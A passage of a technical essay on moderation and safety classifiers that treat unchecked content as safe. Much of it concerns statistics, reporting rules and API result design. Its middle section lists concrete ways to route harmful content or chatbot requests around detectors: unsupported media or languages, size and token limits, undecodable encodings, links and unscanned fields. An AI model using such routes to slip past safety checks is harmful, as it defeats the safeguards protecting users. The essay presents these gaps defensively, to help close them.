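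A few correct labels won't repair the data. If user complaints led moderators to relabel 1,000 typical examples of the 9,000 hateful images, only one in nine plainly hateful images would be labelled hateful. A model that learned to match these labels would give such an image a score of about 0.11, far below a threshold of 0.5. Ordinary labelling mistakes go in both directions and may partly cancel out, but these mistakes all label hateful images as not hateful, and those are the images the new detector is meant to catch.

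Testing a detector on the same records doesn't reveal the problem. A new detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 8,100 hateful images and 14,550 harmless ones. If every stored label is 0, all 22,650 flags count as false positives, and a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score. The company could therefore reject the working detector.

If the zeros were blanks instead, the training program could leave those images out when learning to detect hate and still use them for violence, which the old detector did assess. The blanks would also show the platform that it still needed labelled examples of hateful images.

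### Two tests of OpenAI's detector on hateful images

Published research can contain the same confusion. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested how well three commercial or open detectors recognise harmful AI-generated images. Eight people rated 1,500 generated images for violence, sexual content, self-harm, hate speech and harmful stereotypes, with at least four ratings per image. The researchers counted even mildly harmful images as harmful.

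The table gives the results for OpenAI's detector. AUC measures how well the detector ranks harmful images above harmless ones, and random guessing gives 0.5. The second column comes from OpenAI's documentation.

| Harm | Does OpenAI assess images for it? | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Yes | 0.94 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| Self-harm | Yes | 0.95 | 14.9% | 93.3% |
| Sexual content | Yes | 0.92 | 30.4% | 98.2% |
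| Hate speech | No (text only) | 0.49 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Stereotypes | No such category | 0.47 | 8.2% | 5.2% |

The AUC is above 0.9 for each harm that OpenAI's model assesses in images, and no better than guessing for the other two. Recall alone does not show this difference, because it is low for both self-harm and hate speech. The detector ranks self-harm images well (AUC 0.95), but its threshold is too high, so a developer could catch more of them by lowering it. No threshold would help with hate speech. The pattern holds when mild cases count as safe, with an AUC of 0.96 for violence and 0.49 for hate speech.

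Giakoumoglou and colleagues say that OpenAI's detector and Google's ShieldGemma lack specific categories for hate speech and stereotypes, so they used the highest score in any category. The 4.3% therefore measures how often hateful images were flagged for something else. Judging by their ratings, about 16% of the 1,500 images were hateful, but only 3.5% of the images this method flagged were. Flagged images were less likely to be hateful because many images in this collection were gory or sexual without being hateful.

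It is also unclear how the substitute score was calculated. In the published figures, it produced about 300 flags, while the violence category alone produced about 380. The score is described as the highest in any category, which can't produce fewer flags than a single category at the same threshold, so the calculation must have differed somehow from that description.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues, however, interpret the hate figures as weak detection. They write that OpenAI's detector "flags almost nothing" and suggest that detectors struggle partly because their training data consist mainly of real-world images. That might explain some of the missed violence, but it explains the hate result poorly, because the same detector ranked the same kind of generated images very well for violence, sexual content and self-harm. A simpler explanation is that the model does not assess images for hate,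 as OpenAI's documentation states.

Amazon's Rekognition caught only 6.8% of the hateful images, with no false alarms. The researchers do not list it among the detectors without a hate category, so its low recall seems to reflect a real weakness, or perhaps a narrower definition of hate. ShieldGemma has no hate category, yet it had the highest recall, 56.0%. Only 22.4% of the images it flagged were hateful, not far above the 16% in the whole collection. Ranking the three detectors by recall compares one that checks for hate with two that catch hateful images only while checking for other things.

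The images in that study vary in how obvious the hate is, and the raters agreed less about hate than about violence. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. The paper is mainly about disguised images, but it also tests detectors on 62 pictures that display hate openly, 23 with slurs and 39 with symbols such as the swastika. Here is how many each system flagged.

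| System | Slurs (of 23) | Symbols (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft's image moderation | 0 | 5 |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation | 5 | 17 |
| Q16, an open-source classifier | 16 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, asked about each image | 23 | 39 |

OpenAI built its moderation model on GPT-4o, which recognised all 62 images when the researchers asked whether they were hateful, offensive or inappropriate. The underlying technology can evidently detect this kind of hate, so the moderation model's 2 out of 62 most likely reflects what OpenAI designed the endpoint to assess. Qu and colleagues note that the model has no explicit hate category and say that they used its overall flag. Microsoft's image moderation does have a hate category, so its 0 out of 23 on the slurs is a failure at something it assesses, unlike OpenAI's 1 out of 23. The test contained no harmless pictures,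 so it measures only recall, and a system that flagged everything would have matched GPT-4o.

### What benchmarks and transparency reports should publish

Researchers should still test unsupported combinations, because users will send hateful images whether or not a detector can assess them, but they should label the results separately from ordinary misses. For each category and type of content, a benchmark should state whether the developer claims to support that combination, how many items went unchecked, and whether the score comes from that category or from a substitute.

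A platform should also publish two recall figures. On the invented platform, a detector with 90% recall on text catches 6,300 of the 7,000 hateful texts and none of the 9,000 hateful images. Its recall is 90% on the content it assesses and 6,300 / 16,000, or 39%, overall. Engineers can use the first figure to improve the detector, while the second shows how much hate gets through. A platform that reports how common hate is should also report the share of posts that went unchecked, the bounds, and the size and method of any audit.

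The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires some of this. Under Article 15, companies' reports on their use of automated moderation must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Article 42 requires very large platforms and search engines to break these indicators down by official language of the member states.

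The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the templates that companies must fill in. They have to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, but a breakdown by images, audio, video and text is optional. The section on automated moderation has no row for content that a classifier could not assess, although companies can add explanations in a column for context. A platform could therefore report 90% recall for its hate classifier when that figure is correct only for text, and leave readers to assume that it also covers images.

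The breakdown by language doesn't close this gap, because the rules exclude an item from the accuracy figures for individual languages if the violation lies only in the image. The seaside post from earlier, with its harmless caption and hateful cartoon, would not count in any of them. This exclusion makes sense for measuring performance in a language, but it means the report's most detailed figures leave out purely visual hate.

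The template can also lead to verification bias. Companies use it to report the "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". A company can calculate precision from the content it removed, but recall also depends on the harmful content it left up, which it can estimate only by sampling. But the rules require companies to describe how they calculated the indicators, so a reader may be able to tell whether they took such a sample.

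Companies must also give a measure of users' exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of all views. Recording unchecked posts as zeros would distort this measure. The template does not say how to count content that nobody checked. If every post on the invented platform had the same number of views, the company could report 0.7% from its records or 1.6% from an audit. The very large platforms have used these templates since the second half of 2025. For other companies, the first reports to cover a full calendar year under the common schedule are for 2026 and are due by the end of February 2027.

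## How attackers gain when unchecked content counts as safe

The statistical errors described so far arise even when nobody tries to cause them. But people who want to post hate or misuse a chatbot can find out what the detector examines, often from public documentation. If a platform allows everything the detector did not examine, these people can send harmful material in a form it does not assess, without having to fool it.

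### Misleading a detector and routing around it

An attacker can mislead a detector into clearing harmful content that it examines, such as a hateful statement that contains no slurs. An attacker can also route around the detector by posting harmful content that it doesn't check. In the running example, a detector with 90% recall misses 10% of hateful texts, and a careful writer may get more than that through. A hateful picture that the detector doesn't assess always gets through, and posting it takes no skill.

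A gap in a detector's coverage helps an attacker only if the recipient can read what the detector did not. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents such a case for its web firewall, a program that screens requests to a website. On some services the firewall examines only the first 8 KB of a request's body, but if it allows the request, the website receives the whole body. A hateful post on a social network does little damage if none of its readers know the language, but a harmful request to a chatbot in the same language may still work, because chatbots understand many languages. One defence is therefore to deliver only the parts of an input that the detector examined, which doesn't require a better detector.

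Most other defences work against one kind of attack and do nothing about the other.

| Defence | Against misleading | Against routing around |
|---|---|---|
| Training on disguised examples of harm | Helps | No effect |
| A lower threshold for flagging | Helps, with more false positives | No effect on a score of 0 |
| A second detector with the same coverage | Helps if it makes different mistakes | No effect |
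| A detector for the missing language or medium | No effect | Helps |
| Reviewing or holding unchecked content | No effect | Helps |
| Random audits by people | Reveal the problem | Reveal the problem |

When a detector accepts altered text that it cannot decode, it still returns a score, but the attacker gains as much as if the detector had skipped the text. Sending known positives through each channel, as described earlier, is a practical way to find such gaps.

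### Seven kinds of gap

Companies describe many of these gaps openly, because developers need to know about them.

- The medium may be unsupported. OpenAI's moderation model, for example, does not classify audio.
- The language may be unsupported. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that these guardrails, which screen messages to and from chatbots, are "ineffective with languages that aren't supported".
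- The content may exceed a size or length limit. Model Armor, a similar service from Google Cloud, skips files and text over 4 MB. Its limits also differ by filter, with 10,000 tokens for harmful content and 130,000 for sensitive data, so a long document can fall within one limit and exceed the other.
- The encoding may be unreadable. LiteLLM, software that passes requests from applications to language models, includes attachments that fail to decode in its list of those it cannot scan.
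- A link may stand in for the content. LiteLLM's list also has attachments that consist only of a web address or a file reference. The detector then has nothing to examine, although the recipient may be able to open the link.
- Harmful text may sit in a field outside the scan. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a connection to Google's service that inspects only chat prompts and replies. AWS's firewall skips its rules about a request's body when the request uses a protocol called gRPC, but still applies its other rules.
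- An attacker may provoke a failure of the check. An accidental fault affects harmless and harmful content alike, whereas a provoked one affects the content that the attacker wants to get through.

An attacker gains from a gap in checking only when the software also treats "unchecked" as "allow". LiteLLM, for instance, blocks attachments it cannot scan unless the developer changes a setting.

### A dashboard that shows improvement

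In this invented example, people send a platform 1,000 harmful items a day. The detector catches 90% of those sent as text and does not examine images. At first, 10% of the harmful items are images. Then senders learn that images get through, and the share rises to 60%.

| Harmful items sent as images | Harmful texts | Caught | Texts missed | Images missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
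| 10% | 900 | 810 | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| 60% | 400 | 360 | 40 | 600 | 640 |

The number of harmful items caught falls by 56%, while the number missed more than triples. This looks like a large drop in harm on a dashboard that counts only what the detector catches. Measured recall on text stays at 90%, so tests of the detector don't show the increase in misses either.

A real improvement could produce the same dashboard. If the harmful items fell to about 444 a day and images still made up 10% of them, the detector would again check 400 harmful texts and catch 360. The platform would then miss about 84 items a day instead of 640.

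Counting images is not enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose the platform receives 50,000 posts a day, of which 15,000 are images and 1,000, the usual 2%, are harmful. When 500 harmful items move from text to images, the number of images rises by only 3%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation, but the share of images that are harmful rises from 0.7% to 3.9%. A random sample of 300 images would contain about 2 harmful ones before the shift and about 12 after it.

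The shift can also make a sensible policy wrong. If a miss is weighted 20 and a review 0.5, as earlier, the platform should allow an unchecked post when its chance of harm is below 2.5%. Allowing the images is correct at 0.7%, but doing so attracts more harmful ones, and at 3.9% the platform should review them. An estimate made before posters adapted is no longer valid, because whether a post goes unchecked now depends on whether it is harmful.

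Improving the text detector would help little. Raising its recall from 90% to 95% would catch 20 more items a day, and even a perfect text detector would miss 600. An image detector with only 50% recall would catch 300 of them. The example probably overstates how readily people switch to images, since someone who types an insult in anger is unlikely to turn it into a picture first, though organised groups have more reason to make the effort.

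### Why silence should count against a sender

Economists have studied the similar problem of what a buyer should conclude when a seller leaves something out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, because buyers can count them afterwards and enforce a guarantee. But the seller can be vague or say nothing.

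If the label reads "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabeled box is empty. Buyers pay only for the smallest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

The same logic applies to posters with different levels of risk. Suppose four groups send equal numbers of images, and 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% of their images are harmful, which averages 2%. The platform treats every unchecked image as having a 2% chance of harm, but posters can show they are safer than that by sending images in a checkable form. The groups at 0% and 1% gain by doing so. The remaining two groups average 3.5%, so the 2% group also gains by switching, and only the 5% group still sends unchecked images.

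A platform that records unchecked content as 0 makes the opposite assumption to Grossman's buyer. It is like a buyer who pays for 100 apples whenever the label is missing, which gives every seller with fewer than 100 a reason to leave the label off.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches Grossman's result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. He calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". His proof requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. A moderation system that returns the same 0 for "cleared" and "unchecked" violates the second condition. The result also depends on the salesman being unable to lie. A poster who supplies a transcript of a recording could leave out the insult, so the platform should produce the transcript itself.

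Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything unreported is no better than the worst fact reported. A detector with a length limit is in a similar position whenever the sender decides which part of the input falls within the limit, so a clean opening is weak evidence about the rest.

### Readers who trust too much

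People are less sceptical than these models assume. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. The amount senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

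A platform that never opens its unchecked images gets no feedback on them. Its software may keep treating them as safe for years, while attackers learn from every post that gets through. A VoxEU column on disclosure research argues that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Similarly, an explicit "unchecked" result would let software distinguish a missing check from a safe result.

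### Honest senders who cannot reveal

The argument for scepticism assumes that every sender could reveal the truth. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers two theories of why company managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. In one, investors do not know whether the manager has any information. Silence may then mean either that the news is bad or that the manager has nothing to report, so investors cannot assume the worst, and managers with bad news can pass as uninformed.

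The apples show how much cover this gives. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that a share q of sellers cannot count their apples. The others label a box only if it holds more than some cut-off t, written as a fraction of 100. A seller exactly at the cut-off must do equally well with or without a label, so t has to equal the average content of unlabelled boxes:

t = (q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × t × t/2) / (q + (1 − q) × t).

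The solution is t = √q / (1 + √q). If every seller can count, t is 0 and everyone labels their boxes. If a quarter cannot count, t is one third, so sellers who can count but have fewer than about 33 apples leave their boxes unlabelled, and half of the unlabelled boxes come from sellers who cannot count. Even if only 1% cannot count, sellers with fewer than about 9 apples can pass as sellers who cannot count by leaving their boxes unlabelled.

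Attackers have less cover when a platform knows which users could have sent content it can check. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that the cut-off below which firms withhold news falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. Platforms often know which languages and file types their detector supports, and whether their app let the user send text. An image from a user who could have typed the same message calls for more suspicion than a voice message from an app that accepts only voice.

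### Classifiers that do not reward withholding

Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, study the problem for automated decisions. Their example is an American college that accepts either of two entrance tests, the SAT or the ACT. An applicant who took both can withhold the worse score, and the college cannot tell that applicant from one who took only one test.

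Suppose each score is either high or low. In the example's data, the college wants to accept applicants with a high ACT and no SAT, but reject those with a high ACT and a low SAT. It cannot do both, because the second group would hide their SAT scores. The most accurate policy that accounts for this accepts only applicants with a high SAT, so it rejects honest applicants who took only the ACT and did well.

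Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if withholding a fact never improves the outcome. In symbols, let f(x) be 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and let x′ be what remains of application x after the applicant removes some facts. The classifier is truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′) for every x and every such x′.

One of their methods combines several smaller classifiers and accepts an applicant if any of them does. Each classifier uses a fixed set of facts and rejects any applicant who has not supplied all of them. Supplying another fact can therefore give an applicant another chance of acceptance, but it cannot turn an acceptance into a rejection.

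The researchers tested this method on credit records from four countries, after removing 20% of the values at random to imitate innocent gaps. They compared it with an ordinary classifier that fills each blank with the average or most common value. Good and bad credit risks were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Credit data | Ordinary classifier, nobody withholds | Ordinary classifier, applicants withhold | Truthful classifier, either case |
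|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.2% | 70.1% | 79.5% |
| Germany | 66.3% | 52.3% | 62.5% |
| Poland | 72.9% | 50.7% | 67.8% |
| Taiwan | 65.7% | 50.1% | 64.8% |

When applicants withhold information, the ordinary classifier does little better than guessing on three of the four data sets. The truthful classifier avoids this, but it is 0.7 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate if nobody withholds anything. The test assumes that applicants know exactly how the classifier works and always choose their best option, so real losses may be smaller.

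Applicants gain by withholding a fact only when the value substituted for it looks better than the truth. In a version of the Australian test with four facts, the substitutes counted against applicants, and withholding lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy only from 79.6% to 79.1%. A 0 for an unchecked hate category is also a substitute, and the most favourable one possible.

Most research on strategic behaviour towards classifiers concerns people who alter their data, which usually takes money or effort. Altering data is closer to misleading a detector than to avoiding one. Krishnaswamy and colleagues study people who only withhold data, and they point out that withholding is a problem only when some data are missing for innocent reasons. Otherwise a college, for example, could reject every incomplete application.

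### Attribute hiding and the no-gain rule

The same weakness exists in access control, the software that decides who may open a file or use a service. In many modern systems, a request carries a list of attributes, such as the user's job or employer, and a policy uses them to decide whether to grant access. *PTaCL* (Crampton and Morisset, 2011) describes a company, A, that shows confidential files to its employees unless they also work for its competitor, B. If someone who works for both can remove B from the request, it lists only A as an employer, and the system grants access. Crampton and Morisset call this an attribute-hiding attack.

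Their remedy first assigns each condition in the policy one of three results: the request meets it, the request does not meet it, or the attribute is missing. When an attribute is missing, the system works out which decisions would be possible if the condition were met and if it were not. It grants access only if "allow" is the only possible decision.

This stops a user who hides every employer, but not one who shows A and hides B, because the request still names an employer. Crampton and Morisset offer two fixes. The system can get its attributes from a source that reports either all of a user's employers or none, or it can restrict how people write policies. They prove that, with suitable restrictions, if the system allows a partial request, it would have allowed the full request too.

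The second solution's restrictions rule out a policy like "Allow A unless B", because it accepts the partial request and refuses the full one. The company would have to ask for positive evidence instead, such as a certificate that the employee has no other employer.

The rule "publish unless the detector finds hate" has the form "allow A unless B". A safer rule is "publish only if the detector examined every part for hate and cleared it". Publishing then requires a negative result from a completed check, which nobody can get by keeping content away from the detector.

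Hiding information from a check should never make the outcome more permissive if the recipient still gets that information. This rule does not apply when a poster deletes the hateful cartoon from the seaside post, because readers do not see the cartoon either.

Developers can test their own policies against the rule. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, built a tool that searches an access policy for cases where hiding an attribute helps an attacker, and then searches for a proof that there are none. A person can do this by hand for the seaside post and the single category of hate, because the caption and the cartoon can each be flagged, cleared or unchecked, which gives only nine combinations. "Publish unless something is flagged" fails the test because, when the caption is cleared, changing the cartoon from flagged to unchecked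 changes the outcome from blocked to published. "Publish only if both are cleared" passes because a post with an unchecked part is always blocked.

Human review complicates the rule, because sending an unchecked post to a reviewer is more lenient than blocking it outright. An attacker's gain depends on the final chance of getting through. Suppose the detector misses 10% of hateful texts and the platform blocks the rest. If reviewers see every unchecked image and wrongly approve 14% of the hateful ones, an attacker gains only slightly by switching from text to images. If reviewers have time for only half the images and the platform publishes the rest, 57% of hateful images get through. If the platform leaves the rest unpublished, 7% get through, and switching no longer helps.

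### Users who have no checkable version to offer

A strictly applied no-gain rule penalizes people who have hidden nothing. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, just as immigrants without a credit history may be unable to get a credit card. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if one applicant could succeed without supplying any facts, everyone could. Crampton and Morisset note that some users may simply not want to reveal certain attributes.

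The rule can also make honest users look more suspicious. Suppose a platform starts holding 10,000 unchecked posts, of which 200 are harmful. If 80% of the harmless posters switch to a checkable form and the harmful ones do not, 1,960 harmless and 200 harmful posts remain. The chance that an unchecked post is harmful rises from 2% to 9.3%, although nobody still in the group has changed their behaviour. The platform could cite the higher figure to justify harsher treatment, but more than 90% of the held posts would still be harmless, and many would come from people who could not switch.

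Even users who write openly and in full may have little choice but to send messages that content filters don't support, because of their language. For Amazon's guardrails, AWS lists Hausa, Somali, Zulu and Hindi in Latin letters as supported for "denied topics", the subjects that a developer chooses to ban, but not for the content filters. The "Classic" tier supports only English, French and Spanish for both.

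Exempting unsupported languages would be fairer, but the risk depends on the recipient. On a social network, an attacker who switches to Hausa reaches only people who read Hausa. But a chatbot may understand Hausa well enough to carry out a harmful request, and translation software makes switching easy, so the exemption would give attackers back the advantage the rule is meant to remove.

A platform can avoid some of this conflict by converting content into a checkable form itself. It can transcribe recordings, extract the words from pictures, or translate messages into a language the detector supports. Honest users then have nothing extra to do, and attackers lose the benefit of using an unsupported form. But if a translation leaves out an insult, the detector will clear the translation, and the platform will record a hateful message as examined and safe. The platform therefore needs to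 test the conversion as well as the detector, using content already known to be harmful.

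## How a detector should report what it checked

For each category and each part of a post, a developer needs to know whether the check ran and what it found. A score between 0 and 1 can't show whether the check ran, because every number on that scale already describes how strong the signs of harm are. Marking a missing check with a number outside the scale, such as −1, would cause errors. A program that flags scores above 0.5 would treat −1 as the safest score of all, and any average that included it would be too low. The detector has to report separately whether the check ran, and software that combines several results needs a rule for the missing ones.

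### Combining flags when some are unknown

OpenAI's overall flag joins thirteen yes/no values with "or", so it is true if the content is harmful in any category, such as hate or violence. In the 1930s, the logician Stephen Kleene worked out how to combine such values when some are unknown.

| A or B | B is true | B is unknown | B is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is true** | true | true | true |
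| **A is unknown** | true | unknown | unknown |
| **A is false** | true | unknown | false |

You can work out a cell by replacing each "unknown" with true and then with false. If the answer is the same every time, the cell takes that value, and otherwise it is unknown. For example, "true or unknown" is true because the missing value can't change the answer, while "false or unknown" is unknown because the answer depends on the missing value.

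In the war-film response, `violence` was true, five categories were false, and the model had not assessed the other seven. One true value is enough to flag an input, so the overall flag was correct. If someone sends a holiday photo of a beach without text and the model finds nothing, six categories are false and seven are unknown, so the overall value should be unknown. OpenAI's endpoint returns `flagged: false`, which overstates the result.

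A true result can also become unknown later. Suppose a moderator looks at the war-film frame, decides the violence is acceptable and overturns the flag. The remaining values are six false and seven unknown, as for the beach photo. A moderator who sees only "flagged for violence" may approve the frame without knowing that nobody has checked it for hate.

Kleene's rule treats the categories as unrelated, which loses some information. An image with no sexual content can't belong to `sexual/minors`, so a negative result for `sexual` is some evidence against `sexual/minors`. But the negative result may be wrong, and OpenAI's definition of `sexual` centres on content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", which may leave out some abuse images. The value for `sexual/minors` should therefore remain unknown.

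Access control uses a similar rule. XACML, an OASIS standard language for writing access policies, has four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy matched the request) and Indeterminate (an error prevented a decision). Policy writers choose how to combine the decisions of several rules. Under "deny-overrides", a single Deny settles the result, as a single flag does in a harm detector. If no rule returns Deny but a rule that could have done so fails, the combined decision is Indeterminate, even if another rule returns Permit. A failed harm check is always this kind of failure, because it could have hidden a flag. If the failed rule could only have returned Permit, a Permit from another rule stands. XACML labels each error with the decisions it may have hidden so that software can tell these cases apart.

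Another XACML option, "permit-unless-deny", returns Permit whenever no rule returns Deny, even if every rule failed. Software that publishes a post unless a flag is true works the same way. In its draft of version 4.0, OASIS warns about the related shortcut of treating NotApplicable as Permit. People can write the same web address in several ways, and if a policy fails to recognise one of them, the shortcut lets the request through.

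### Whether every image would come back as unknown

Under Kleene's rule, OpenAI's endpoint would return "unknown" instead of an overall false for every unflagged image sent alone, and moderators would soon ignore that result.

A verdict with a stated scope avoids this. For the beach photo, it would be "nothing found in 6 of 13 categories", followed by the names of the seven that the model did not assess. The names matter because a count alone can mislead. Three of the six assessed categories are forms of self-harm and two are forms of violence. The seaside post, with its harmless caption and hateful cartoon, has a higher share of its checks completed. The model assesses the caption for all thirteen categories and the cartoon for six, which covers 19 of 26 input-category pairs, or 73%, but the seven unchecked pairs include the only harm in the post.

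Developers can also get a definite answer by asking a narrower question. A wildlife forum that worries only about violence and sexual content in pictures can combine just `violence`, `violence/graphic` and `sexual`. All three are false for the beach photo, so the combined result is false, which accurately answers the forum's question. The forum has to choose the categories based on the harms it cares about. If its software used whatever categories the detector supports, every check would look complete, even if the detector couldn't check for some of those harms.

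### What current services return

The table compares five services: OpenAI's moderation, Google's Model Armor and SafeSearch, the guardrails in Amazon's Bedrock, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

| Service | Sign that a check did not run | What the sign covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model Armor | An execution state | Each filter, with a summary for the request |
| Bedrock guardrails | Counts of guarded and total characters and images | The whole request |
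| OpenAI moderation | An error in place of scores | One side of the conversation |
| OpenAI moderation | A missing entry in the list of applied input types | One category |
| Azure AI Content Safety | An error response | The whole request |
| SafeSearch | The value "unknown" | One category |

Model Armor comes closest to reporting separately whether a filter ran and whether it found anything. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines an execution state for the first and a match state for the second, and each filter has both. The result can include a message explaining why a filter was skipped. For the request as a whole, the field `invocationResult` is SUCCESS if every filter ran, PARTIAL if only some did and FAILURE if none did.

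A filter that did not run can't find a match, so "no match found" together with PARTIAL means only that the input passed the filters that ran. Google's description of the overall match state obscures this by explaining "no match found" as "input passed all filters". A developer who reads only the match state gets the same false reassurance as from OpenAI's zero.

The execution state is also less detailed than the match state. The sample response in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* has separate match states for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, but a single execution state for all four. A single state cannot show that the filter was able to assess a message for harassment but not for hate speech.

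When a text is longer than a filter's token limit, Model Armor follows Kleene's table. As Google Cloud explains, a filter that finds a match still returns "match found", since nothing in the rest of the text could undo it. A filter that finds no match returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found". For example, only the filter for sensitive data accepts a 50,000-token document in full, so if the document is harmless, that filter would return "no match found" and the filter for hate would return "execution skipped".

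Other limits are harder to see in the results. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the service scans only the first 256 links in a message, and the result for that filter has no field for the number of links it skipped. The virus scan, by contrast, returns the number of bytes it scanned. Model Armor also does not decode encoded text, so a result can show a successful execution even when the filter could not read the input.

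Bedrock measures how much of a request its guardrails covered. AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* has one part for text and one for images. *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* gives the number of guarded characters and the total, and *GuardrailImageCoverage* does the same for images. If a guardrail examined only the caption of the seaside post, the counts would be 26 of 26 characters and 0 of 1 images, showing that the image was not checked.

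A developer can compare the totals with what the software was supposed to send. But the counts don't show which characters or images went unchecked, or for which categories. AWS supports some languages for banned topics but not for its content filters, and a single count of guarded characters can't show that difference. Both counts are optional, so a program must not treat missing counts as evidence of full coverage.

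OpenAI's combined interface can return either scores or an error, and it gives each result a type so that software can tell the two apart. OpenAI's Java sample also stops if a result is missing, has an unexpected type or lacks a true/false flag. An error replaces the scores for all thirteen categories, so it can't show that the model assessed an image for only six of them. The developer still needs the list of applied input types to see that.

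A chatbot's answer can also appear on the screen before OpenAI has checked it. If the developer displays the answer as the model generates it, the moderation scores arrive only when the answer is complete. Until then, the accurate status for the visible text is "pending".

Azure returns a severity for each of four harm categories. In Microsoft's sample response for an image, the severity is 2 for hate and 0 for self-harm, sexual content and violence. Azure assesses images for all four, so these zeros are findings, unlike OpenAI's zero for hate. Microsoft's *Image Operations* explains that a failed request produces a separate error response. The results have no field to show that a check covered only part of the content. A 2024 preview of a combined check for text and images needed such a field. Microsoft's *Multimodal API Private Preview Documentation* explains that the service read at most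 1,000 characters of the text inside an image and cut off the rest, but the sample result contains only categories and severities.

SafeSearch, an older Google service for images, gives its ratings in words instead of numbers. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy), each with a likelihood. In Google Cloud's sample code, the scale runs from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with "unknown" before it at position 0. Many programs give a number the value 0 until something sets it, so a likelihood that nobody filled in reads as "unknown" rather than "very unlikely". Google Cloud's code for Model Armor's execution state also reserves 0 for "unspecified", while 1 means success and 2 means skipped. However, a program that flags every SafeSearch picture at position 4 ("likely") or above will pass a picture at position 0,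 because "unknown" is at the safe end of the scale.

### What virus scanners and health records do

Antivirus software has dealt with unreadable files for much longer than safety classifiers have. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, labels each engine's result. In VirusTotal's *File Analyses*, "harmless" means that the engine classifies the file as safe, "undetected" that it gives no verdict, and "type-unsupported" that it can't analyse this type of file. Engines that fail or run out of time get separate labels. Suppose that 70 engines receive a file, 40 return "undetected" and 30 return "type-unsupported". Reporting detections as "0 of 40" describes the evidence better than "0 of 70", which is true but counts the 30 engines that couldn't analyse the file.

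VirusTotal's single-word result has an advantage over Model Armor's two fields. If there are enough words to choose from, one word can report both whether the check ran and whether it found a match, and a program can't read one fact without the other. With two fields, a program can read the match state and ignore the execution state.

A detector with too few result labels will mislabel some inputs. ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, stops reading a file when it reaches a size limit. By default it then marks the file "OK", according to a manual page on the Open Build Service, a site for packaging Linux software. Administrators can turn on an alert for such files, but ClamAV then counts them as infected. A user on its mailing list posted a scan that had exceeded a limit and ended with the line "Infected files: 1". *Local virus scanning with ClamAV*, a guide for developers of the British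 government's website, describes an error named `InfectedFile` that may mean merely that a file was too large to scan. ClamAV responds differently when another program streams a file to it. In an example from Liferay, a software company, it returned "ERROR" with a message about the size limit, which is the only accurate result of the three.

The scan on the mailing list had reached both a size limit and a time limit, but the output named only the size limit. Snyder (2025), a ClamAV developer, explained in a reply, *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV*, that the program records both alerts but normally reports only one. A detector should therefore be able to give several reasons why the same content went unchecked. If it names only one, a developer may fix that problem and find that the file still can't get through.

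A detector's reason for not checking an input needs to be specific enough to act on. OPSWAT's *Scan result codes and explanations*, for the MetaDefender scanner, lists separate codes for an archive that is too large, an archive that takes too long to unpack and a document that needs a password. Someone may be able to supply the document's password, but giving the scanner more time wouldn't help.

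FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, prevents a missing value from looking like a real one. A test result can contain either a value or a coded reason why it is missing, such as "not-performed", "unsupported" or "error". It can't contain both, so a result marked "not-performed" can't also contain a reassuring 0.

### A specimen response

Here is how a detector could report on the seaside post if the developer asked about hate and violence. The scores and the version name are invented.

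```json
{
  "outcome": "incomplete",
  "not_checked": [
    "hate: image",
    "hate: caption and image together"
  ],
  "checks": [
    {
      "category": "violence",
      "parts": ["caption", "image"],
      "status": "nothing_found",
      "reasons": [],
      "score": 0.002,
      "version": "detector-3.1"
    },
    {
      "category": "hate",
      "parts": ["caption"],
      "status": "nothing_found",
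      "reasons": [],
      "score": 0.0001,
      "version": "detector-3.1"
    },
    {
      "category": "hate",
      "parts": ["image"],
      "status": "not_checked",
      "reasons": ["image_not_supported"],
      "score": null,
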